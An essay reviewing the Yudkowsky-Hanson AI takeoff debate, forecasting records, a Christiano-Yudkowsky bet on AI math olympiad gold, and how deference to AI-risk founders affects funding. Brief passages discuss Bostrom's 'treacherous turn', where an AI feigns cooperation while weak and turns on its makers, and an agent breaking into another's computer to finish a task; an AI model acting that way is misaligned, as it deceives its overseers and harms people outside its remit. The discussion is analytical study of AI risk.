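Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought that machine intelligence would be extremely important and would probably arrive this century, but they disagreed about how suddenly and where it would grow. Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM", in which a single AI would improve within weeks or hours until it was far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team of programmers, much like the teams of the time, would add a few deep insights to the published research, work on them for a while, and produce an AI able to reprogram itself. Hanson also expected machines to speed up growth enormously, but thought the improvement would be spread across an economy of AIs and their owners.

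Much of the argument was about hardware. If intelligence depends mainly on finding the right program, an AI in a basement could rewrite itself overnight. If it also needs vast computing power, the AI has to rent, buy or steal machines, which takes longer and is easier to notice. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. Hanson thought that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more intensively. He expected superintelligent machines to get their abilities mainly from computing power and "content", meaning accumulated knowledge.

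In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel picked out four reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting a few insights to be enough. A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. The brain doesn't look very complicated compared with a computer operating system. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but do no science, so a small change in design seems to have made a huge difference. And natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind.

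Garfinkel thought these reasons far too weak for such an extreme forecast. He was willing to suppose, from the size of the genome, that about ten million lines of code would be enough to train a system with all of a person's abilities. But training that system might still take more computing power than anyone has, so the code could be short even if insight wasn't the bottleneck.

Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky, when pressed by Hanson, had suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>) in not much more than a week. Yudkowsky's actual words, which Garfinkel quoted in a footnote, are more moderate. When Hanson brought up the figure, Yudkowsky replied, "Twenty orders of magnitude in a week doesn't sound right", unless Hanson meant the tail end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky suggested some number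 of years to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before nanotechnology, and some more after that.

Yudkowsky therefore rejected the figure as a description of the whole process. He also spoke only of "improvement", which need not mean economic output. Garfinkel replied in the same footnote that even ten orders of magnitude with a delay would be a very extreme prediction. His reply is fair, but anyone who remembers only "twenty orders of magnitude in a week" is judging Yudkowsky on a number he did not propose and mostly did not accept.

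### Scoring the debate claim by claim

In 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn searched the book for predictions that could be checked against fifteen years of evidence, and published the results as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Using a single document made it harder to cherry-pick and allowed Yudkowsky's predictions to be compared with Hanson's. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

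| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before emulations of human brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system carry over easily to others? | No | Yes | Hanson |
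| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |
| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Not much | Very much | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few deep insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, but thought a reasonable reader could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

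Hanson's worst forecast was about Cyc, a project in which people enter facts such as "Bob works as an engineer" by hand as logical relations. He admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world, and the most capable AI systems have never needed it. In a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Zack Davis pointed out an even clearer error. Hanson had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use random human writing. Language models learned from human writing without anyone first having to build an AI that could use Cyc.

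This makes it harder to decide how much credit Hanson deserves for stressing content. He was right that AI would need a huge amount of human knowledge, but he admired a project that had people type it in. One of 1a3orn's readers thought the review credited Hanson with predictions he would not have accepted, because Hanson's view implied that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, could not work. Hanson looks prescient if his prediction was only that content matters, but badly wrong if it also covered how AI would get that content.

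He has a stronger case on computing power. People usually date the deep learning boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network. From then until 2020, the computing power used in machine learning projects doubled about every six months. 1a3orn thought that someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been extremely surprised by this.

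One commenter objected that researchers in 2008 might have discovered today's methods a little faster if they had been sent modern chips, but would have got pretty far even with the hardware of the time if they had been sent the papers describing those methods. Yudkowsky similarly attributed the heavy use of computing power to researchers' cognitive limitations. Both may be right about how AI could have been built, but Yudkowsky had described how he expected people to build it.

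The verdict on sharing is less certain. Designs did converge, as Hanson expected, and engineers often reuse parts of one trained network in another. They can also merge some networks by averaging the numbers inside them. But commenters pointed out that averaging works only if the networks had the same starting values and the same early training. One commenter would have judged Yudkowsky right about sharing, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch.

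In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. Yudkowsky claimed this as a victory for his view that accumulated human knowledge counts for little. Hanson replied that his own view had always allowed for narrow tools that could improve quickly without such knowledge. Later, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II* did need human games to get started, and developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn thought Hanson comes out slightly ahead if language models are the more important precedent for general intelligence, but perhaps not otherwise.

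The claim Yudkowsky relies on most is the hardest to find in the book. He later recalled telling Hanson that humans can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". He thought events had since gone even further in his direction than he had argued, because GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could do many things with a simple design. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. Yudkowsky had said that an AI capable of human-level biology research could also learn many other jobs, and that about ten insights might separate the AI of the time from superhuman AI. But a system can be general without being simple, and a few insights can lead to a complicated machine, as they did with rockets.

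Yudkowsky has also acknowledged that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a general system needed and how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. In 2008 he had told Hanson that AI could make very fast progress by rewriting itself, but he could now imagine it reaching or passing human level without doing so. If so, he was right that AI would be general, but the route he described may turn out to be unnecessary.

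### Christiano's verdict

Paul Christiano also judged the debate, in a comment under Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how optimistic to be about AI progress, and had done unusually well in expecting general methods to beat ones designed for a particular task. He was especially critical of Hanson's forecast that human-level AI might take about 300 years. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability, and extrapolated from their answers. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, had estimated 5% progress in twenty years on reasoning by analogy. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind she used, and it got nine right.

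Christiano thought events had gone against Yudkowsky on the central question of whether a small group could suddenly take over the world. AI projects already cost billions of dollars, and the idea of nine people doing it looked even less likely than it had in 2008. Yudkowsky had also argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between the idiot and a chimpanzee. This may be true of brains, but Christiano thought it was doing poorly across many fields as a forecast that AI would pass quickly from mediocre to brilliant.

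Christiano still judged Yudkowsky's overall view in 2008 to be better than Hanson's. He and 1a3orn agree that Hanson was right about computing power, and they differ mainly over what else to count. Christiano included Hanson's 300-year forecast, which counts heavily against Hanson. 1a3orn counted only claims in the book and noted that both men had been very unsure about dates. Garfinkel thought events had favoured Hanson on computing power and data, but he called some of Yudkowsky's other views more reasonable than Hanson's and said that Cyc looked like a dead end. All three could accept one another's facts and still disagree about whose forecasts were better.

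### A bet worth one bit

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction that they disagreed on and that events would soon settle. In late 2021, they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six hard problems. Christiano set out the terms early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no number.

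In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the company said the model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

The terms had already caused some confusion. Early in their discussion, Yudkowsky had spoken of AI being able to win gold by the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

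Before the result, Christiano had worked out how much the bet should count. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so a win would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. A reader who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky's approach a 67% chance of being the better one, up from 50%. A reader who had started at 10% would now be at 18%.

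Even updating by a factor of 2 may be too much, because neither man had thought about the question for long. A commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

Some other people made better forecasts than both men. One commenter put the chance at 30%, based on little more than intuition. When the prediction market opened, a trader pushed its price down from 58% to 40% because he thought it was too high.

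| Forecast | Chance of gold | Bits ahead of Christiano, given that AI won gold | Bits ahead if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Commenter | 30% | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Early market price | 40% | 2.3 | −0.6 |

The market used play money and behaved oddly at first, so its early price deserves little weight. But the comparison shows that Yudkowsky's success was modest. Like Christiano, he expected AI to fail, and his forecast trailed that of a crowd of amateurs by more than Christiano's trailed his.

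The bet was never likely to provide much evidence about the two men. If 16% was the right probability, the expected evidence in Yudkowsky's favour was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. They would have needed about twenty independent bets of this kind to expect a single bit. They had looked for other bets, including on things Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled before what Christiano called "the end of days". Yudkowsky had named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Such a boom would count against Yudkowsky, but until it came, Christiano could answer that there was still time. Christiano admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on it before 2045 unless the world ended.

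The result may be stronger evidence about AI than about either forecaster. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%. Both changes would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view, and they are much larger than any change the bet justifies in how much to trust Yudkowsky.

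### Whether language models refuted the old warnings

A different dispute concerns what the founders had expected to be difficult for AI. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened part of MIRI's early case. MIRI's writers had stressed that human values are complicated and would be hard to specify for a machine. In one of Yudkowsky's old examples, a man asks a device to get his mother out of a burning building, and the device blows up the building and throws her clear. GPT-4 could easily recognise that this was not what he wanted. Barnett concluded that one part of the alignment problem, producing something a computer could use in place of human judgement, was proving easier than MIRI had suggested. He didn't claim that the whole problem was solved, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand human values.

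Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want. They thought the hard part would be making it care. A fraudster may understand honesty well enough to predict what an honest person would do, without wanting to be honest.

This answers anyone who thinks that GPT-4's grasp of ethics shows it to be safe, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett. Without a way to state their values, people would have two problems: stating them and getting an AI to adopt them. Language models seem to have made the first much easier. MIRI can reasonably say that the second was always more important. But its early parables did not always distinguish the two, so critics can read a passage as a failed prediction while defenders read it as a warning that still applies.

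Nick Bostrom was clearer about this in *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI with the goal of making people smile that does so by paralysing their facial muscles. He wrote that the AI might well understand that its designers had not meant this, but would have no reason to care. The book therefore did not predict that AI would misunderstand people.

Bostrom also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, passes careful tests in a closed environment, and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. Some of the book's defenders say that today's helpful language models are just what he predicted. One critic replied that this defence would be valid only if the models were pretending to be benevolent as part of a long-term plan to take over the world.

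Suppose Bostrom's theory gives a 90% chance that weak AI systems will behave well, and a more optimistic theory gives 95%. If they do behave well, the odds shift towards the optimistic theory by a factor of only 1.06. Critics are therefore wrong to treat good behaviour as strong evidence against Bostrom's theory, but his defenders can't count it as a success either. Testing whether AI systems behave differently when they believe nobody is watching would provide better evidence.

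Bostrom was cautious about dates. He reported surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and he thought the experts had put too little weight on much later dates. Progress since 2014 suggests he was wrong to adjust in that direction, though this isn't settled. Yudkowsky's early forecasts had the opposite problem, with dates that were too early.

### A record that nobody kept

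In a May 2022 post, Jotto999 objected to the idea that Yudkowsky had a forecasting record at all. Jotto999 first accused Yudkowsky of claiming to have a great one. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this was unfair because Yudkowsky had only suggested that he understood AI better than most forecasters, which might be true of someone with hardly any record. Jotto999 accepted the correction and changed "claimed" to "implied".

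In April 2022, users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores people's forecasts, brought their average date for a weak form of AGI forward by about five years. Yudkowsky, who had been mocking the site, complained of watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" years after he had, and asked whether its users could forecast their own next change. Within a month, the date had moved by a similar amount again, after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could hold a conversation and play video games. Yudkowsky counted this as a successful prediction.

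Several readers disagreed. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he had only asked a question, and most people would have forgotten it anyway. Another commenter thought the prediction was too easy to deserve credit, because the average moved so much that it was likely to drop by five years at some point over three years. The figures he later reported support his view. The forecast date was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 some time later.

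One of the forecasters also explained why he moved his own date from 2034 to 2026 after Gato. The question required a single system that could handle both language and games, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to combine them. Gato changed his view of what researchers would choose to build, which may have little to do with the larger changes that Yudkowsky thought everyone had been slow to see.

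Yudkowsky's few explicit bets do not strengthen his record as a forecaster. A registry of bets listed two that he had lost and none that he had won. He had lost one at even odds and the other at odds of twenty to one in his favour, so the second loss is weak evidence of poor judgement. Another reader recalled that he had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the stock market reached its lowest point of the year. The timing was impressive, but it was one purchase, and people more readily remember purchases that work out.

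Yudkowsky has said that he avoids naming years because he fears that the numbers he states will be worse than his intuitions. He may be right, but without stated years nobody else can check those intuitions. A defender replied that hardly anyone in the field meets Jotto999's standard, and that it was misleading to single out Yudkowsky. That is a good objection to the tone of the complaint, but Yudkowsky still lacks a forecasting record, and unlike him, most of the others who lack one had not been mocking forecasters who keep one.

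Kokotajlo's later forecasts are much easier to check. In April 2025, he and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario that describes, month by month, how AI might take over AI research. Readers can compare each stage with what has happened by that date. The scenario is only one possible path, so a missed date doesn't by itself show how surprised Kokotajlo and his co-authors should be, but they also published probabilities for the main dates.

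### Compared with whom?

Yudkowsky's defenders often compare him with people who were not thinking about AI. In 1999, he wrote that 2020 was the most realistic estimate for when a self-improving AI would surpass humanity. Critics count this as a failure, but one defender counts it as a success because almost everyone else at the time would have dismissed the idea or placed it in the very distant future. The defender guessed that Yudkowsky's estimate implied about a 15% chance of this happening between 2025 and 2030, and that even unusually sensible people would have said about 1%.

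On those numbers, Yudkowsky would be almost four bits ahead of the sensible people if such an AI arrives by 2030, but it had not arrived by October 2026. If 2020 was his median, he put at least half of his probability on dates that have now passed, while they put almost none there, so he is currently at least one bit behind. A single event could reverse the score, and the calculation depends on probabilities that the defender supplied, since Yudkowsky gave none in 1999.

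How good Yudkowsky's record looks depends just as much on whom he is compared with. Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky looked good beside Hanson and beside people in the community who had expected AGI to take another fifty or a hundred years. But he agreed that people who had based their forecasts on the computing power of the human brain had done remarkably well, and much better than Yudkowsky. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used this method, which Yudkowsky had repeatedly dismissed in the debate with Hanson. Moravec and Kurzweil had also taken advanced AI seriously when few others did, so comparing Yudkowsky with them is a better test of his judgement than comparing him with the general public.

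The right comparison depends on what a reader wants to know. Someone wondering in 1999 whether to think about AI at all would have done better to listen to Yudkowsky than to almost anyone she was likely to meet. A reader in 2026 choosing between his estimate of the danger and Christiano's needs to know how their forecasting records compare.

### The old claims in 2026

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, defended the small team in his 2022 exchange with Christiano under Jotto999's post. He estimated that OpenAI had about thirty employees when it released GPT-2 and sixty when it released GPT-3, and he thought a handful of the best could have done most of the work. Christiano answered that even fewer people had built GPT-2, but that GPT-2 was nowhere near taking over the world and the projects were growing quickly.

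About ten months later, Zack Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his view, and said he had become less confident in it over the previous year. He still expected small groups to stay less than twelve months behind the leaders. This is one of the few times in the debate that someone made a fairly clear prediction and then acknowledged evidence against it.

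Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of how AI would develop has fared badly so far. By October 2026, no small team had produced an AI that leapt ahead of the rest of the world within weeks, and the most advanced AI still came from companies with enormous amounts of money and hardware. His broader claim that AI could improve itself very quickly is still open, and AI that helps with AI research is evidence for it. But Hanson also expected machines to help build better machines. Christiano thought that a team made three times as productive by an AI coding tool would fit Hanson's story better, especially if the tool's makers sold it to everyone instead of keeping it to themselves.

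The gains would support Yudkowsky over Hanson only if they stayed inside one project and built on one another faster than competitors could copy or buy them. Christiano expected something close to Yudkowsky's outcome, but over years instead of months, with huge amounts of computing power and improvements that looked like ordinary research. If he is right, both sides will be able to find passages in the old debate where they seem to have predicted it.

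Misbehaviour by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, raises a similar difficulty. If an agent breaks into someone else's computer to complete a task, that is some evidence for the founders' warning that capable systems will pursue goals by means their makers never intended. It also weakens the argument that well-behaved chatbots show alignment is easy. But it doesn't show that the agent wants power for its own sake, or that its makers couldn't correct the fault in the next version. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to become dangerous, so such an incident does little to settle whether the probability of catastrophe is moderate or close to 100%. Repeated failures to correct the same behaviour as systems became more capable would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky's higher estimate.

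## Whether the weight given to a founder changes decisions

If a reader would make the same choices however much she trusted Yudkowsky, she has little practical reason to study his forecasting record. In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Richard Ngo argued that most decisions are roughly like this, and that very few depend on a trusted thinker's exact probabilities. Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI safety team, agreed about people whose job is to find new ideas, but disagreed about people who have to decide now where to send money or what to teach newcomers.

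### What near-certain doom does to other work

Shah's clearest example was biosecurity, which includes work to prevent a pandemic that could kill everyone. Such work can save humanity only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, that is possible in only one future out of 10,000, which reduces the work's value by the same factor. Shah put the chance below 50%, which reduces the value by a factor of less than 2.

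The 99.99% was hearsay, and the 95% suggested in the thread may be closer to Yudkowsky's considered view. One commenter guessed from the style that Yudkowsky had written an anonymous survey response that gave 96% and 98%. At 95%, the value of biosecurity work falls by a factor of 20, compared with a factor of 2 at 50%. Shah replied that the gap was still large, though much smaller than before.

| Chance of doom from AI | Biosecurity's remaining value in preventing extinction | Factor lost |
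|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 95% | 5% | 20 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The factor hardly changes between 5% and 50%, then grows very quickly as the estimate approaches certainty. But few people defer to one person completely. Suppose a donor gives 30% of her weight to an adviser who says 95% and the rest to one who says 10%. Her own estimate is 35.5%, and biosecurity keeps 64.5% of its value. If the first adviser says 99.99% instead, biosecurity keeps 63%. If she doubles his weight to 60% and he still says 95%, it keeps only 39%. So for someone who defers to Yudkowsky in part, the dispute over his exact figure matters very little compared with how much weight she gives him.

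Ngo had a different objection. He inferred that Yudkowsky also thinks money can do very little to make AI safer. If Yudkowsky's views reduce the value of biosecurity by a factor of 20 but the value of AI safety grants by a factor of 100, deferring to him on both points would favour biosecurity. Shah answered that Yudkowsky's view leaves plenty of useful ways to spend money. A funder could pay influential people millions of dollars to spend a week on the arguments, or fund an attempt to copy a human brain in software before anyone builds AGI. As Shah understood him, Yudkowsky approved of such projects but didn't expect anyone to carry them out.

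### Ninefold or twofold

Ngo asked readers to suppose that Yudkowsky's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, so that he says 90% when he should say 45%. This would be a terrible result for a forecaster. But people who fund AI safety are so unsure what any project will achieve that, in Ngo's view, a factor of 2 should very rarely make them reject a project they would otherwise fund.

Another commenter objected that a factor of 2 can be crucial where a policy might do great harm as well as great good. In nuclear policy, for instance, every available strategy might lead to war. If a policy's expected benefits are one and a half times its expected harms, halving the benefits makes it a bad policy. Ngo replied that, at least in alignment, people who want to do good should avoid projects with such a narrow margin. That advice is sensible for someone choosing a project, but a government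 deciding whether to restrict AI can't always avoid a close decision.

Shah also asked whether funders should set up an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems, which Yudkowsky had mentioned in *AGI Ruin*. He guessed that Yudkowsky, given more energy and better project management, would expect to reduce the risk of extinction by about ten percentage points, and would expect the rest of the field, fully funded, to reduce it by at most 0.01 points. These figures would make helping Yudkowsky a thousand times as important as all other alignment work, but Shah himself thought it was ten to a hundred times less important. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made so large a claim for himself.

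Ngo then did his own calculation, assuming that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are true. If Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and Ngo gives them 10%, someone who defers entirely to Yudkowsky will value the organisation nine times as highly as someone who defers entirely to Ngo. But Ngo thought the real disagreement was between two more moderate positions. For simplicity, he also assumed that every other safety researcher shares his view.

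- Someone who gives Yudkowsky no more weight than a typical safety researcher will put the chance at about 0.1.
- Someone who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be will first cut his 90% to 45%. If she then gives that figure 30% of the weight and Ngo's 10% the other 70%, she gets 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205.

The organisation is therefore about twice as valuable to the second person as to the first, which Ngo considered a small difference.

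Shah called this "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". He compared it to choosing between a charity that treats children for parasitic worms and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. If one donor thinks the supporters of deworming have a 70% chance of being right and another thinks 50%, Ngo's method makes deworming only 1.4 times as valuable to the first donor as to the second. The method also seems to imply that if a critic gives a project's supporters a 10% chance of being right, the project can be at most about ten times as good as one the critic prefers. Shah asked why anyone would then bother to compare causes.

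The missing quantity is how much good a project does if its supporters are right. Suppose the health organisation would reduce the risk by 10 points if Yudkowsky is right about his own importance, and by 0.1 points if he is wrong. A funder who gives his view no weight expects a reduction of 0.1 points. At 10% weight she expects 1.09 points, about eleven times as much, and at 20% she expects 2.08, slightly less than double the figure at 10%. So Shah is right that giving Yudkowsky's view some weight rather than none can greatly change a project's expected value, and Ngo is right that, for someone who already gives it some weight, doubling that weight at most doubles the expected value.

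### Combining advice instead of probabilities

It became clear later in the exchange that Ngo didn't want people to average probabilities at all. A month later, *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) set out an alternative for people who can't merge several worldviews into one. A worldview, in his sense, can be an ideology, a scientific paradigm or one person's outlook, as long as someone can work out which opinions follow from it without drawing on any other worldview.

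In what Ngo called the epistemic approach, a person judges how accurate each worldview is, combines their probabilities, and acts on the result. He gave the example of a student considering applying to MIT. One adviser says she will very likely get in and very likely regret going. Another says she has almost no chance but would be happy there. If she averages the chance of admission and the chance of happiness separately, she will be more optimistic than either adviser about getting in and being happy. Ngo thought people usually make this mistake of averaging correlated quantities separately.

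Under Ngo's policy approach, the student asks each adviser what to do, and both tell her not to put much effort into applying. More generally, a person estimates how useful each worldview's advice is, works out which decisions matter most under each, and looks for a plan that gives each worldview influence over those decisions. Ngo compared this to a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, with votes in proportion to its weight.

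Voting on one question at a time can lead the delegates to overspend. Suppose three delegates with equal votes consider three projects that would each cost half the budget, and each delegate supports a different pair. Every project wins by two votes to one, so the parliament approves spending one and a half times its budget, although each delegate's own plan was affordable. If the delegates vote on the projects in turn and stop when the money runs out, whoever sets the order decides which project loses. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay, apparently Ngo, wanted delegates to negotiate a joint plan instead. For example, Yudkowsky's delegate might give up any claim to the biosecurity money in exchange for some of the time spent teaching the most promising future researchers. The commenter admitted that nobody knew how to conduct such negotiations in general, and that the problem might have no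 solution.

The approach also changes what counts as a good track record. A person who never believes extreme claims will usually be right, but one missed catastrophe could outweigh all those successes. Someone who gives a dangerous technology a 90% chance of arriving within a decade will probably recommend the same precautions as someone who gives it 50%. For these reasons, Ngo put originality and direction ahead of calibration.

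Shah agreed that the quality of someone's past advice would be the better guide, but thought it extremely hard to measure. Ngo considered Yudkowsky an easy case because his main effect had been to get people to work on alignment earlier. Shah thought this effect was probably good but was less sure of its size. Several machine learning researchers had told him they dismissed the subject because of Yudkowsky, and Bostrom might have published *Superintelligence* without Yudkowsky. Shah also wondered whether Yudkowsky's forceful writing led people to work on the wrong problems. Benson-Tilsen's *The problem of graceful deference* complains that the field neglected campaigning against AGI, so even the advice Ngo considered clearly good is open to dispute.

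When Ngo posted *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* on LessWrong, a commenter objected that he was treating other people's thinking as a black box. The commenter argued that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so a reader should find those claims and examine them. Yudkowsky, for instance, claims that no combination of certain conditions would make alignment easy. Ngo answered that Christiano and most other alignment researchers think such a combination exists. A reader who adopts both claims holds a contradiction, but may still find that the two sides recommend compatible actions. The commenter thought such a reader should admit that one claim is wrong and that she doesn't know which. In the end, the two largely agreed that a reader with time to examine the claims should do so, and that Ngo's method is for someone who has to act before she has finished.

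### One budget, two methods

An invented example shows how the methods differ. A funder has $100,000, two possible projects and two advisers. One adviser puts the chance of doom from AI at 95% and the other at 10%. Each scores the projects by how much good they would do per $10,000, and the scores stay the same however much the funder spends. Both think the biosecurity project would earn 20 points if humanity survives AI, so the alarmed adviser scores it at 0.05 × 20 = 1 and the moderate one at 0.9 × 20 = 18.

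| Project | Alarmed adviser's score | Moderate adviser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | 18 |
| Campaign to halt advanced AI | 30 | 4 |

A funder who merges the two views takes a weighted average of the advisers' scores and gives all the money to the option with the higher average. With 30% of the weight on the alarmed adviser, biosecurity scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 18 = 12.9 and the campaign scores 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 4 = 11.8, so biosecurity receives all the money. A funder who splits the money lets each adviser direct a share equal to his weight.

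| Weight on the alarmed adviser | If the funder merges the views | If the funder splits the money |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All to biosecurity | $10,000 to the campaign, $90,000 to biosecurity |
| 30% | All to biosecurity | $30,000 to the campaign, $70,000 to biosecurity |
| 50% | All to the campaign | $50,000 to each |

A funder who uses merging makes the same decision until the weight reaches about 33%, when the whole budget moves at once, while a funder who uses splitting moves some money with every change in the weight. Neither method depends much on the alarmed adviser's exact probability. If he says 99.99% instead of 95%, the merging funder switches at 32% instead of 33%, and the splitting funder changes nothing.

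The scale of the scores affects merging but not splitting. If the alarmed adviser doubles both his scores, he still prefers the campaign by the same ratio, so the split stays the same. But the merging funder, at 30% weight, now moves all the money to the campaign. Ngo considered this sensitivity to scale a serious defect, because people with different values have no common unit in which to compare their scores. When both advisers are estimating the same thing, such as the reduction in extinction risk, they do have a common unit, and merging does more expected good if the funder trusts the weights. Splitting is safer when she doesn't trust them or when the advisers want different things.

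*The train to crazy town* similarly contrasts maximising expected choiceworthiness, which resembles merging, with worldview diversification, which resembles splitting. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, has said it faces this choice because it finds several worldviews plausible and they favour different grants.

### Decisions that depend on the weights

Shah found Ngo's model reasonable but pointed out that the weights still matter a great deal. A funder who lowers someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of her resources elsewhere, or $20,000 of the $100,000 budget. Bargaining can stop the delegates from working against one another, but it doesn't increase the budget. Garfinkel's essay was about how large Yudkowsky's weight should be, so Ngo's model makes the essay more relevant on this point.

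Ngo replied that moving another tenth of the money would make little difference in alignment, because the field didn't know how to use more funding. He thought moving people would matter more, but preferred them to act on strong views of their own. Shah answered that somebody has to introduce newcomers to the subject before they have such views. If organisers raise Yudkowsky's weight from 10% to 20%, they will start 40 of every 200 newcomers on his reading list instead of 20, and many of those people may go on to different research. The choice of list matters because Shah and Yudkowsky probably disagree about which reading helps. Shah gave a typical set of alignment papers over a 50% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher, and guessed that Yudkowsky would give it less than 1%.

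Career advice can be just as sensitive. Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, put the existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and the risk from biology at about 1–3%, largely deferring to a colleague on the biological figures. She still advised some generalists, people good at operations, writing or research, to move from AI to biosecurity, because it was more neglected and offered more straightforward work. At a 25% chance of doom from AI, biosecurity keeps 75% of its value in preventing extinction, but at 95% it keeps only 5%. A generalist who accepted the rest of her reasoning but took Yudkowsky's estimate would therefore divide the value of moving by 15, which could easily reverse the advice.

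The replies to Cotra show that such a choice also depends on other judgments. Eli Lifland asked whether she had left out the value of making a future with AI go better, beyond preventing extinction. Cotra answered that most generalists in AI were working on takeover and misuse, so the comparison was fair for them. The philosopher David Thorstad doubted that there was much evidence for existential risk from biology. If he is right, a generalist might reasonably stay in AI even with a low p(doom).

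Other decisions hardly depend on how much anyone defers. Garfinkel put AI risk at only a few per cent and still took it very seriously, so someone deciding whether to take it seriously will reach the same answer with his estimate or Yudkowsky's. An experienced researcher who can judge two alignment projects herself also has little use for a founder's p(doom), since both projects address the same danger. She would need to know why he thinks one of them will fail.

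## How much people in the field defer, and the norms proposed against it

Garfinkel and Ngo both thought that many people gave Yudkowsky too much weight. But in the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo added that most effective altruists should give him considerably more. Both claims could be true if a minority follow Yudkowsky closely and most others hardly listen to him. But these are only impressions, which depend on whom each man talks to. Garfinkel mentioned some worrying anecdotes but did not describe them.

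### Whom people say they follow

The best evidence comes from a survey about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quoted a timeline had worked it out themselves. He thought people were treating one another's figures as independent when they all came from the same few people (he used ten as an illustration). He advertised the survey in the same post, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered it that month.

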